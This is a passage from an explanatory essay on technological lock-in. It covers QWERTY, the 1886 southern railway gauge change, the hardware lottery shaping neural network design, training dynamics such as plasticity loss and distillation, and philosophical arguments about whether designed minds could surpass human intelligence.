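QWERTY was also a good solution to Sholes's original problem. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) reports a test using the 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*. Typing the text on Sholes's machine would have raised neighbouring typebars one after the other 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. The popular story that Sholes wanted to slow typists down is therefore probably wrong.

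Galbraith and Kay go further and argue that QWERTY survives on its merits. They find that typists alternate hands on common letter groups more often with QWERTY than with Dvorak's layout, but they counted only the ten most common pairs and five most common triples. They also point out that few computer users change their layout, although free software now lets them. That is weak evidence, because these users would still have to relearn how to type, the same burden that David thought kept QWERTY in place.

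Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan used laboratory markets to look for lock-in. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), they found no case in which participants stayed with an inferior product. But people in a small experiment can switch far more easily than millions of typists, employers and teachers can.

QWERTY is still an example of lock-in, because people had learned to use it and kept it after the machine it suited was gone. But it is poor evidence that technologies get stuck with bad designs, since the loss seems to be a few per cent at most.

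### Thirteen thousand miles in two days

A costlier lock-in affected the railways of the southern United States, and their managers ended it almost all at once. Most southern tracks had a gauge, or distance between the rails, of 5 feet, while by the 1880s most other American railways used 4 feet 8½ inches. Where the two gauges met, workers had to move goods to another train or refit the cars with different wheels. Linda Hall Library's *The Transcontinental Railroad* reports that workers could refit eight to ten cars an hour, so a train of 50 cars would have taken five or six hours.

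A southern railway that changed its gauge alone would have gained a connection to the North but lost its connections to its neighbours, so the railways had to change together. Gross (2019), in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*, describes how southern railways converted 13,000 miles of track on 31 May and 1 June 1886, dates their managers had fixed at a meeting in Atlanta. Many of the companies already belonged to a cartel, which made it easier for them to act together.

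Crews did most of the work beforehand. *The Days They Changed the Gauge* explains that they had to move only one rail inwards, by about 3 inches, so they hammered in the inner spikes at the new position well in advance. Workers also had to adapt the trains. A contemporary account, Chest of Books' *The Change Of Gauge Of Southern Railroads In 1886 Part 2*, describes a lever that could bend each brake hanger to fit in less than two minutes. About a week early, one company converted some 200 miles between Rome, Georgia, and Selma, Alabama, and sent men from its other divisions to watch and help. Railways spent the last 48 hours clearing their lines, according to Chest of Books' *The Change Of Gauge Of Southern Railroads In 1886 Part 3*.

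Gross (2016), in *The Ties that Bind*, found that a large amount of freight then moved from steamships to railways on the same routes. He found no sign that prices fell or that total shipments grew, probably because the cartel kept prices up. The cartel, which had made the change possible, may therefore have withheld much of the benefit from its customers.

A lineage can't make a change like this, because nothing makes the necessary mutations occur together. Ten mutations that each arise once in a hundred million births would occur in the same newborn only once in 10<sup>80</sup> births, and sexual reproduction would soon separate them. A caterpillar rebuilds much of its body inside a pupa while living on stored food, but the genes that direct this rebuilding also evolved step by step, and each version had to produce an insect that could survive and breed.

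Some railways used a more gradual method, closer to what evolution can do. They laid a third rail so trains of both gauges could use the same track. Gene duplication can help a lineage in a similar way.

### The hardware lottery

In computing, lock-in could do much more harm than slowing typing by a few per cent, because the available machines determine which ideas researchers can test. In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits existing hardware and software, even if other ideas are better.

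Her main example was the neural network, a program made of simple connected units whose connection strengths change during training. Researchers knew the basic training method by the 1980s, but ordinary processors were too slow to train large networks. Graphics processors, developed mainly for video games, perform many simple calculations at once, and neural networks need the same kind of arithmetic. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats in pictures. A year later Adam Coates and colleagues trained a network of similar size on three machines with graphics processors.

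The transformer, the network design behind most language models, suits these processors especially well. Earlier language networks usually processed a text one word at a time, and each step needed the result of the one before. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, can process all the words of a training text together, so it can use thousands of small processing units at once. Its main drawback is that it compares each word with the others, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons.

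Engineers then adapted hardware and software to the transformer. Nvidia, the leading maker of graphics processors, had released its programming system, CUDA, in 2007, and researchers built many of their tools on it. In 2022 the company released a chip with circuits it called a "Transformer Engine", and Tri Dao and colleagues published FlashAttention, a method that makes the comparisons while moving far less data to and from memory. A new kind of network has to compete with the transformer and with years of work on making it run fast, which is an example of the increasing returns in Arthur's model.

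### Is a better design being missed?

Neural networks performed poorly for decades on the machines of the day, and many researchers gave up on them, which supports Hooker's concern. Another good idea could be in the same position now. In 2019 Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google reported that capsule networks, a design meant to represent the parts of an object and their positions, ran slowly on existing chips because programmers had tuned the software for more common operations. This made the design expensive to test at a large scale.

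Hardware also affects the design of the transformer's rivals. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Dao introduced in 2023, reads a text in order and keeps a summary of fixed size, so its work grows only in proportion to the length of the text. In 2024 they looked for a version that suited existing chips, and simplified Mamba's internal mathematics so that it could use matrix multiplication, which those chips do especially fast. The new version's central calculation ran two to eight times as fast, but the network was less flexible than the original.

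But the transformer also has advantages that don't depend on the hardware. It can refer back to every word of a long text, while a summary of fixed size can't hold every detail. In 2024 Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia compared networks with 8 billion adjustable values. Pure Mamba networks did worse than the transformer at copying from a text and learning from examples in it. A hybrid that made the transformer's comparisons in only about 7 per cent of its layers beat the transformer by an average of 2.65 percentage points on 12 standard tests. This looks more like a trade-off between retaining detail and reducing computation than a limit left by history.

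In 2025 the Chinese companies Alibaba and Moonshot AI released large hybrid models in which three out of four attention layers used a method that needs less computation. MiniMax, another Chinese company, had also used a hybrid but went back to full comparisons for its M2 model that October. It said that the alternative method had done worse on problems with several steps of reasoning, and that the software for it was less mature. The weaker reasoning results suggest that the transformer is better for some tasks, but returning to it because its software is more mature is an example of lock-in.

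AI companies are not completely tied to Nvidia's chips. Google trains its models on chips it designed, and in October 2025 the AI company Anthropic announced plans to use up to a million of them. However, these chips also specialise in multiplying large matrices, so although they give customers another supplier, they don't make very different networks much easier to train.

Some other chips depart further from the graphics processor. Cerebras makes a chip the size of a dinner plate with 44 gigabytes of memory spread among its processing units, so data travels less far. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras. A month earlier Nvidia had licensed technology from Groq, whose chips also keep data close to the processing units. Both deals were mainly about running trained models quickly. They show that buyers will pay for a different design when its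 benefit is clear, but most of the models they run are still transformers.

None of this can rule out a much better design that nobody has developed. Arthur faced the same problem with steam cars. Petrol engines gained a decisive lead in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better. In 1970 a NASA study concluded that a steam car could weigh about the same as an ordinary car and cost no more in fuel. But steam engines for cars had not received comparable investment over those 70 years, so nobody knows how good they might have become. The evidence from computing is better, because researchers have trained some of the transformer's rivals at a similar size and on the same data as transformers. So far those rivals have mostly improved on the transformer's efficiency, and the most successful ones keep part of its design.

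### Who pays for the steps in between

An animal with a harmful mutation bears the loss itself by leaving fewer offspring, but engineers can shift a loss to someone else. The southern railways gave up traffic for a few days in return for decades of through trains, and in Arthur's model the maker of technology B could subsidise 11 buyers to win over the rest.

When each user has to pay separately to switch, a technology can get stuck much as an organism does. David notes that an employer had little reason to retrain typists, because they could take their new skill to another firm. The wartime Navy paid for the retraining experiment.

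Investors can also support a design while it is still worse than its rivals. Hooker put the cost of developing a new chip at $30 million to $80 million, over two to three years. A large company can afford several failures of that size. A lineage has only limited ways to get through a harmful intermediate stage, such as drift in a small population or a spare copy of a gene. But investors want a return within a reasonable time, so a design that needs decades of work may never attract them. Neural networks survived their unpopular years partly on public money, including funding through a Canadian research programme that began in 2004.

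Engineers can also borrow parts from unrelated designs. The hybrid networks combine Mamba's layers with the transformer's, although different researchers developed them for different purposes. Bacteria can do something similar by exchanging genes, which is often how antibiotic resistance spreads, but animals do it far less. A squid can't acquire myelin from a fish, because myelin depends on many genes and on support cells that develop in the right places. The squid's lineage would have to evolve an equivalent from the cells it already has.

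## Trained neural networks: local search with a restart

Engineers choose the layout of an artificial neural network, but a training program sets the strengths of its connections, called weights, which determine most of what the network can do. The program changes the weights in small steps, and each step depends only on conditions near their current values. Present AI systems are therefore a poor example of free design. Their training is a local search, like natural selection, and could leave a network stuck in much the same way.

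### Following the slope

Training begins with random weights. The program gives the network some examples, such as stretches of text whose next word it has to predict, and calculates the loss, a number that measures how wrong the answers were. It then works out a slope for each weight, which is how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The list of slopes is the gradient. Suppose weight A has a slope of 2 and weight B a slope of −0.5. If the program changes each weight by a hundredth of its slope, in the direction that lowers the loss, A falls by 0.02 and B rises by 0.005. Gradient descent changes every weight at once in this way, then repeats the process with new examples. Low loss corresponds to high fitness, so the search goes downhill.

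Mutations don't follow the slope, so in a large network they make far less progress than gradient steps of the same length. As in Fisher's model, most of a random step goes sideways. In a network with n weights, a gradient step of length 1 moves a distance of 1 along the best direction, while a random step of the same length typically moves 1/√n along it, and half the time it goes the wrong way. With ten billion weights, √n is 100,000, so a random step typically moves a hundred-thousandth as far along the best direction as a gradient step does.

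On an even slope, a search that tries one random step at a time and, like selection, keeps only the downhill ones needs about 250,000 trials to get as far down as one gradient step. The steps it keeps also carry it about 350 step lengths sideways. Calculating a gradient takes only about as much computing as running the network three times on the same examples, because backpropagation, the standard method, works backwards from the errors and finds all the slopes together.

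### What the comparison leaves out

A natural population tests many mutants at once, and recombination brings their improvements together. Otwinowski and LaMont (2019), in *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection*, describe how selection moves the whole population along a gradient that depends on the variation within it. The figure of 250,000 trials therefore understates what selection can do in a large, varied population.

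Real gradients are also noisy. The program calculates each one from a small batch of examples, so it points only roughly along the best direction for the data as a whole. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) proved that if mutations are small enough, a search by random mutation and selection follows the same course as gradient descent on average, with added noise in each run. The larger difference between the two methods is in how many trials they need.

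Random steps can also work much better than 1/√n suggests when the network is already trained. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) adjusted language models with an evolution strategy. In each round they made 30 randomly altered copies of a model, tested them, and moved the original by an average of the alterations, weighted by the copies' scores. Earlier work had used 10,000 copies or more for far smaller networks. On arithmetic puzzles, a model with 7 billion weights improved from 31.2 to 66.8 per cent correct, while the best gradient-based method they tried reached 55.1 per cent.

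*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) found that for most of such a run, every altered copy can be worse than the original, yet the original keeps improving. With so many weights, all the copies lie at almost the same distance from the original, so random damage lowers their scores by similar amounts. The remaining differences between the scores indicate the slope. Averaging preserves this signal and cancels much of the noise. With 7 billion weights and 30 copies, each unit of useful movement still comes with √(7 billion / 30), or about 15,000, units of irrelevant movement, which the network evidently tolerates.

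A lineage can't use this method. If every mutant is worse than its parent, selection keeps the parent's genotype, whereas the evolution strategy calculates a new point from the worse variants and moves there.

Neural networks are still trained mostly with gradients. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reports that pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text, needs large populations. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that the sideways wandering makes the basic method ineffective and unstable even for later adjustments. It is also unclear why random changes help large models. *Neural Thickets* (2026) proposes that a trained model has many near neighbours that are better at particular tasks. But in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) matched or exceeded the reported gains on most reasoning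 tasks by adding random biases to the model's outputs instead of changing its weights.

### Saddle points and connected valleys

Researchers once feared that gradient descent would often stop at a poor local minimum, the upside-down equivalent of a low fitness peak. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, argued that saddle points were the greater difficulty. At a saddle point the slope is zero, but the surface curves up in some directions and down in others, whereas at a local minimum it curves up in all of them. If each of 100 directions were equally likely to curve either way, independently of the rest, the chance that all would curve up would be about one in 10<sup>30</sup>. Fisher used the same reasoning to argue that fitness peaks must be rare, though the directions in a real network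 aren't independent. The plateaus around a saddle point can slow training so much that it wrongly appears stuck.

*Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) explains that later proofs went further, showing that under certain assumptions a network with more weights than it needs has no poor local minima, though some practical problems do have them. In *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) found families of local minima in simple two-layer networks, but also that extra units made the best solutions easier to reach.

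Good solutions also seem to be connected. In 2018 two groups found curved paths between the weights of separately trained networks along which the loss stayed low. Along a straight line between them, the loss usually rises before falling again. This is partly because the neurons in a layer can change places without affecting what the network does, and a layer of 100 neurons has about 10<sup>158</sup> possible orders. According to *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), straight low-loss paths often appear once researchers allow for such symmetries.

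The early examples were mostly image classifiers. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues extended the result to newer designs, including compact transformers, in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025). *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) describes two networks trained on a form of modular addition and connected by a path along which accuracy never fell below 99.85 per cent. Ten repetitions gave similar results, which led to the conjecture that all good solutions to this problem form a single connected region.

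This resembles Gavrilets's picture of connected high ground and is good evidence that the landscape isn't a collection of isolated pits. But the paths join about equally good solutions in networks with the same architecture, and researchers found them by starting from both ends. They don't show that ordinary training would reach a much better solution if one existed. A low loss on the training examples also doesn't guarantee good performance on new ones.

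### Networks burdened by their past

The starting point can affect a network's performance on new examples even when it doesn't affect the training loss. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained an 18-layer network on half of a set of images and then on all of them. They compared this warm start with a fresh network trained on all the images from the start. In the table, SGD is basic gradient descent on small batches, and Adam is a variant that adjusts the step size for each weight.

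| Images | Method | Accuracy on new images, fresh start | Accuracy on new images, warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | SGD | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | Adam | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | Adam | 93.6% | 93.5% |

Both kinds of network fitted their training images about equally well, but the warm-started ones did worse on new images, and the training loss didn't push their weights elsewhere. This is close to a historical limit, because better weights existed for the same architecture but ordinary training didn't find them from the inherited ones. Some training settings closed the gap, but training then took about as long as a fresh start, and the final weights had little relation to the inherited ones.

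Ash and Adams also found a simple remedy, which is to shrink the old weights towards zero and add a little random noise. *Same accuracy, twice as fast* (Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars, 2025) combined this with other changes to training and matched the accuracy of training from scratch on image tasks with up to 2.7 times less computation. A partial restart can therefore keep much of the benefit of earlier training.

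Problems can also build up over many rounds of training. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of picture apart. The networks got up to 88 per cent right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as badly as a simple linear network, or worse, even though the tasks hadn't got harder. In another test, a network learned 100 kinds of object, five at a time. At first it did better than networks retrained from scratch at each stage, but by the end its accuracy was 5 per cent lower than theirs.

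Dohare and colleagues call this decline in learning ability "loss of plasticity." Many of the networks' units had become inactive. In a common type of network, a unit that gives zero output for every example also has a gradient of zero, so training can't reactivate it. When the program regularly gave a small fraction of little-used units new random weights, the networks kept the ability to learn that they had lost under gradient descent alone.

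The same problem has appeared in newer experiments on language models, though in a milder form. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained transformers with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. The models cycled through eight languages, training on each in blocks of 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). After each cycle, they tested how efficiently a copy of the model could learn Vietnamese. Every model eventually became worse at this, but larger ones took longer. The number of blocks before the decline began was about 0.000013 × P<sup>0.83</sup>, where P is the number of weights, so doubling a model's size meant it could train on about 1.8 times as many blocks before declining.

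If this trend holds for larger models, one with a billion weights would begin to decline after 1.8 trillion tokens, and one with 7 billion after about 9 trillion. This is a long extrapolation, but it is roughly consistent with separate evidence. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that a billion-weight model, after further training to follow instructions, did over 2 per cent worse on several tests if it had been pretrained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion. They saw no such effect in 7-billion-weight models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Longer pretraining had made the billion-weight model more sensitive, so a change of the same size did more damage. Fisher's model predicts something similar for an organism close to its optimum.

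Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, found that networks kept much more of their plasticity when one task changed gradually into the next. An abrupt change can leave the weights in a poor valley of the new landscape, but if the landscape shifts slowly, the weights can follow the valley floor. Abrupt change can't be the whole explanation, because Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also saw plasticity decline in models trained on an unchanging mixture of languages.

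### What developers can do instead

Developers can discard a network's weights and train again from scratch. Dohare and colleagues describe this as the most common way to add a lot of new data, even though retraining a large language model may cost millions of dollars. The company can keep selling the old model until the new one is useful, whereas an evolving lineage has to survive at every stage.

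Retraining from scratch isn't always necessary. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes a recipe that let models with 405 million and 10 billion weights learn from new text with almost no loss of performance on the old text. The recipe raises the size of the training steps again and mixes in a little of the original text. Updating a model this way takes less compute than retraining it, but the result doesn't show that a model can go on learning indefinitely.

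A restart also lets developers change the architecture, since the new network doesn't have to work with the old weights. They can still pass on much of what the old network learned by using distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 2015. Developers train the new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of the old one, the teacher. If the teacher gives a picture a 90 per cent chance of showing a dog, 9 per cent a wolf and 1 per cent a car, the student learns from all three figures, so it also learns that this dog looks rather like a wolf.

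The student can have a different internal layout from its teacher. In 2024 Aviv Bick and colleagues used only 3 billion tokens of text to train a version of Mamba to imitate a transformer, though they reused many of the transformer's parts. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained smaller models on answers from its R1 model. DeepSeek reported that one with 32 billion weights solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 47 per cent for a model of the same size that had learned by trial and error.

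The biological equivalent of distillation would be to grow an eye with its photoreceptors facing the light and train it to send the brain the same signals as the old eye. This would remove the need for intermediate eyes that work with a partly turned retina. However, distillation also passes on the teacher's mistakes, and it doesn't by itself train the student to do better than the teacher.

### Automated search for better designs

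Developers also use AI to search for better algorithms and architectures. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the most promising versions become the starting points for more changes. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, which anyone can verify and which is one fewer than a method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work. Google also reports that AlphaEvolve made one calculation in the training of its Gemini models 23 per cent faster and cut their total training time by 1 per cent, though outsiders can't easily check those figures.

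In July 2025 researchers in China reported that their system, ASI-Arch, had run 1,773 experiments and found 106 new architectures that replaced the transformer's comparisons with a method that needs less computation. These results are also self-reported and come from small networks. AI can contribute to theory as well. Dailey and colleagues state that AI tools helped implement their methods in 2026 and supplied "critical ingredients" for their mathematical proofs, though the researchers reviewed the work.

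A language model can rewrite a large part of a program at once, using ideas from other programs, so its proposals are much better informed than mutations. But the search still depends on a score. A design that would help only in a very large network may score poorly in a small-scale test, and the search will drop it.

### What survives a restart

Even when developers start a model with new weights, they usually train it on much of the same text as the previous one, with similar methods, and with software and chips that suit existing designs. If the training data include answers from older models, the new model can pick up some of those models' errors and stylistic patterns.

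Even research on how networks get stuck relies on inherited choices. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues split their text into tokens with the existing tool from Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They also set weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero during training, to the usual value of 0.1. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) suggests that a higher value can make a model easier to adapt later, even if its loss is higher at the end of pretraining. Changing this setting takes one line of code, but a developer who judges settings only by pretraining loss would reject the higher value.

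## The argument that designed minds can escape evolution's limits

Developers who train a new network inherit old data, tools and habits, but they don't have to keep a half-finished design alive and breeding. From differences like this, several philosophers and AI researchers conclude that a deliberately designed mind could be far more intelligent than any human. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

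1. Natural selection produced human intelligence by local search, starting from inherited bodies and using living cells.
2. Some of the limits this process left in the brain don't bind designers.
3. Those limits keep human intelligence well below what would otherwise be possible.
4. Minds well beyond the human range are therefore possible.

Few people in this debate dispute the first premise, and the second is easy to support, since designers can use metal wires and as much electricity as they can pay for. The third often goes unstated, but the argument fails without it, because not every limit that designers escape affects intelligence. For example, designers can avoid the laryngeal nerve's detour, but doing so wouldn't make a mind any cleverer.

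The conclusion is only about what is possible. A better mind could be possible and yet so hard to find that nobody ever builds one, and even an easy design might take decades to develop. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) claims that AI able to accelerate research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. This claim could be false even if the argument above is sound, and it could be true without any mind beyond the human range if enough machines of human ability worked fast enough. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom separates the question of possibility from the question of speed. He treats the rate at which a system's intelligence improves as the skilled effort applied to it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement.

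### Why hasn't evolution done it already?

Anyone who proposes an improvement to the brain has to explain why humans don't already have it. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) call this the evolutionary optimality challenge. They were writing about drugs and genetic changes, but the question also applies to AI. They compare evolution to a supremely good engineer and derive three kinds of answer from the ways the comparison fails.

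The best trade-offs for the brain may have changed since it evolved. A brain that used more energy would have been a burden to hunter-gatherers, who were often short of food, but many people today would gladly burn more calories for more mental energy. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), an updated version of the paper, adds that selection has had little chance to favour reading and arithmetic specifically. A change that improved both might be worthwhile now even if it left less of the cortex for smell or detecting movement.

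People may also want something other than what selection favours. Selection favours traits that increase the number of surviving offspring, and greater mathematical ability might not do that. Similarly, a mediocre mechanic who could never design a good car can still make one better at collecting rain, because its designers weren't aiming for that.

Finally, evolution may have been unable to produce the improvement. Cells can't make high-performance silicon chips. A lineage can also be stuck on a local peak. Bostrom and Sandberg's example is the human appendix, which is prone to dangerous infections. A smaller appendix seems to become infected more often, so if losing it required many small reductions, selection would oppose them. There may also have been too little time. An allele that raises fitness by 0.1 per cent needs about 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01 per cent of a population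 to half of it, or about 230,000 years at 25 years a generation.

The challenge also rules out some proposals. If nobody can say what disadvantage an improvement would have had for our ancestors, Bostrom and Sandberg advise suspecting an unnoticed harmful effect. Drugs that reduce the need for sleep are a doubtful case, because sleep has poorly understood functions besides saving energy. Bostrom and Sandberg also warn that showing evolution couldn't use a particular method isn't enough, since it might have achieved the same result in another way.

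This warning matters for computers because the absence of silicon explains why no animal thinks at the speed of a processor, but not why humans didn't evolve more neurons or better ways of using them. Explaining that requires one of the other answers, such as the extra food a larger brain requires or the small number of extra children that more intelligence would have brought.

### Signs of room above the human level

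*Superintelligence* gives a reason to doubt that humans are near the upper limit of intelligence. Our ancestors started a technological civilisation about as soon as they were intelligent enough, and have had little time to evolve further since. Humans are therefore probably close to the least intelligent species that could have started one. The book also lists advantages that machines could have over brains, including faster parts, more of them, and programs that their makers can copy and edit.

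This reasoning places humans near a threshold, but it can't show how far intelligence extends above it. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tries to answer this from the history of the brain. Suppose a mutation lets an animal do the same thinking with 19 per cent of its energy instead of 20. If more thinking would bring little benefit, selection should favour a smaller brain and use the saved energy elsewhere. But our ancestors' brains grew to several times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky infers that better-organised brains made extra brain tissue more valuable, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light. Selection achieved this with random mutations and no foresight, and he sees no reason why further improvement should suddenly become much harder just above the human level.

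The growth of the brain is good evidence that larger brains were still an advantage at the time. It is weaker evidence about the present. Yudkowsky acknowledges that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people today, so selection for larger brains had probably eased. This would count against a designed mind if the reason was that more tissue no longer added much intelligence, but not if the reason was that more intelligence no longer led to many more children.

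He also points out that people do badly at some simple tasks. Most can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, despite having around 10<sup>14</sup> synapses. This proves there is room for improvement in arithmetic, as was already clear from pocket calculators. It is weaker evidence of room for improvement in planning a hunt or judging a rival's intentions, abilities that have been under selection for far longer.

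Yudkowsky himself raises a more serious objection. Much of the difference between what humans and chimpanzees have achieved, such as landing on the moon, comes from language and writing, which let knowledge build up across millions of people. A species can start to accumulate knowledge only once, and going from no sharing to a little might matter far more than any later increase. If so, we shouldn't expect a machine to surpass us by as much as we surpass chimpanzees.

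Yudkowsky replies that it would be surprising if a species as young as ours had already crossed every such threshold. People still can't copy a skill directly from one brain to another, expand onto new hardware or rewrite the way they think. These abilities would be advantages for a machine, but nobody knows whether any of them would matter as much as language did. He concedes that historical growth records can hardly settle the question.

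### Trade-offs within thought itself

Some psychologists object that the argument treats intelligence as a quantity that can simply be increased. Many mental abilities are compromises, and a mind can have too much of them. Someone who is too persistent, for example, will keep working on a problem when they should give up and try another.

Suppose that t minutes on a problem bring a total reward of 1 − e<sup>−0.6t</sup>, so that the first minutes bring the most, and that it takes 5 minutes to switch to a new problem. The average reward per minute is highest if the person leaves each problem after 2.9 minutes. Leaving after 1 minute lowers it by 28 per cent, and staying for 10 lowers it by 36 per cent. In general, if F(t) is the reward and T the switching time, the best moment to leave is when

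F′(t) = F(t) / (t + T),

which means that the current rate of reward has fallen to the average rate. The ecologist Eric Charnov published this rule in 1976 for animals that feed in one patch after another.

Drugs that increase concentration seem to show the same pattern. Randall, Shneerson and File reported in 2005 that modafinil improved performance only in people with lower IQ scores. In 2009 Martha Farah and colleagues gave people amphetamine and tested how well they could find a word linking several others. Those who normally did badly improved, while those who normally did well got worse.

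Other trade-offs are between abilities. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied Solomon Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limit. Yet Shereshevskii was poor at remembering faces, because he noticed every change of expression and each one made the face look different. If selection has already found the best balance between two abilities, a small further gain in one will bring at least as large a loss in the other. On this view, most ways of improving one part of thought would make another part worse, which is why people aren't more intelligent.

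This is a good reason to be sceptical of pills that promise a better mind. It is a weaker objection to designed minds, because the best compromise depends on the parts a mind is built from. If switching takes 1 minute in the example above instead of 5, the best time to leave a problem falls to about 1.5 minutes and the average reward more than doubles. Persistence still involves a trade-off, but the average reward is higher whatever the leaving time.

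A designer can also avoid some compromises by building separate systems. A machine can keep an exact record of every face it has seen and use a separate system to learn what the pictures of each person have in common. People already do something like this when they store numbers in a phone and rely on their own memory for meaning. The machine would still face some trade-offs, because it would need to decide which system to consult and when to stop.

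### Good designs and weak parts

A broader objection is that evolution usually gets close to the best design, so there is little left to gain. Several parts of the nervous system fit this view. Human vision at the fovea is nearly as sharp as the pupil allows, and wiring takes up almost exactly the share of mouse cortex that minimizes delays. As another reason for caution, Bostrom and Sandberg cite estimates that medical treatment causes 2 to 4 per cent of deaths in the United States. If doctors can do this much harm while repairing damaged bodies, improving healthy ones should be even harder.

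But these parts are nearly optimal only for a given material and energy supply. A squid's giant axon carries signals quickly for a bare axon, but a much thinner one with myelin is just as fast. Even Jacob Cannell, who argues that the brain is close to the limits of energy efficiency, accepts that a machine with more power could run much faster. The medical evidence comes from changes that a living body has to survive, whereas engineers can test a machine and discard it. However, developers don't fully understand trained networks either, so changes to them can also go wrong. Bostrom and colleagues note that expecting to beat evolution becomes more reasonable as technology advances.

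Even a clearly bad part may not be what limits the whole. Yudkowsky illustrates this with meals that each need a hot dog and a bun. Every bun takes 1 unit of work, but the first hot dog takes 1 unit, the second 2, the third 3 and so on. Nine meals take 54 units, 45 for the hot dogs and 9 for the buns. If buns took no work, 54 units still wouldn't be enough for a tenth meal, because ten hot dogs take 55.

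The same is true of a mind. If a person spends 5 per cent of their working time on arithmetic, doing it instantly would increase their output by only about 5 per cent. Even a long list of the brain's defects therefore doesn't establish the third premise unless it includes limits that affect nearly all thought.

Speed is the best candidate for a limit that designed minds could escape. Yudkowsky cites a rule of thumb from neuroscience that neurons can fire only about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second can involve at most about a hundred steps in sequence. A machine that had the same thoughts a thousand times as fast could do a century of thinking in about five weeks. It would still have to wait for experiments, and Yudkowsky doesn't count people who merely think faster as superintelligent. He expects more from better algorithms, which are also harder to predict.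 The third premise is fairly secure if speed counts as part of intelligence, but there is much less direct evidence that designed minds could have thoughts no human could have.

### What can our own evolution show?

Whether such minds would be easy to build is a separate question. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have argued that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers can probably match it soon. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) identify a problem with this reasoning in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* Suppose intelligence is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life. The intelligent inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them. Only intelligent beings can ask how likely intelligence was to evolve, so the fact that it evolved on Earth may not be evidence about how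 likely that was.

How much it reveals depends on an unsettled dispute about probability. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were randomly selected from the people who exist. You were certain to be in one of those rooms if the coin landed heads but had only a 1 per cent chance if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more people. Tails is therefore a hundred times as likely as heads before you learn your room number, and learning it brings the odds back to even.

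The self-indication assumption overwhelmingly favours the view that intelligence isn't extremely hard to evolve, because there would then be far more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom point out that almost no evidence could overturn this conclusion, which some people will see as a reason to reject the assumption. The assumption also implies that the world certainly contains infinitely many observers like us if there is any chance that it does. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, every intelligent species finds that it evolved, whether that was easy or hard, so we need other facts to judge how hard it was.

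One such fact is that advanced abilities evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet both lineages evolved complex learning and memory. Crows and elephants also became intelligent independently of us. We could have existed to ask the question even if these other animals had not become intelligent, so these abilities are probably not very hard to evolve from a simple nervous system. But all these animals inherited neurons from the same source, and the origin of neurons might have been the lucky event. We also don't know whether an octopus's kind of intelligence could be developed to a human level.

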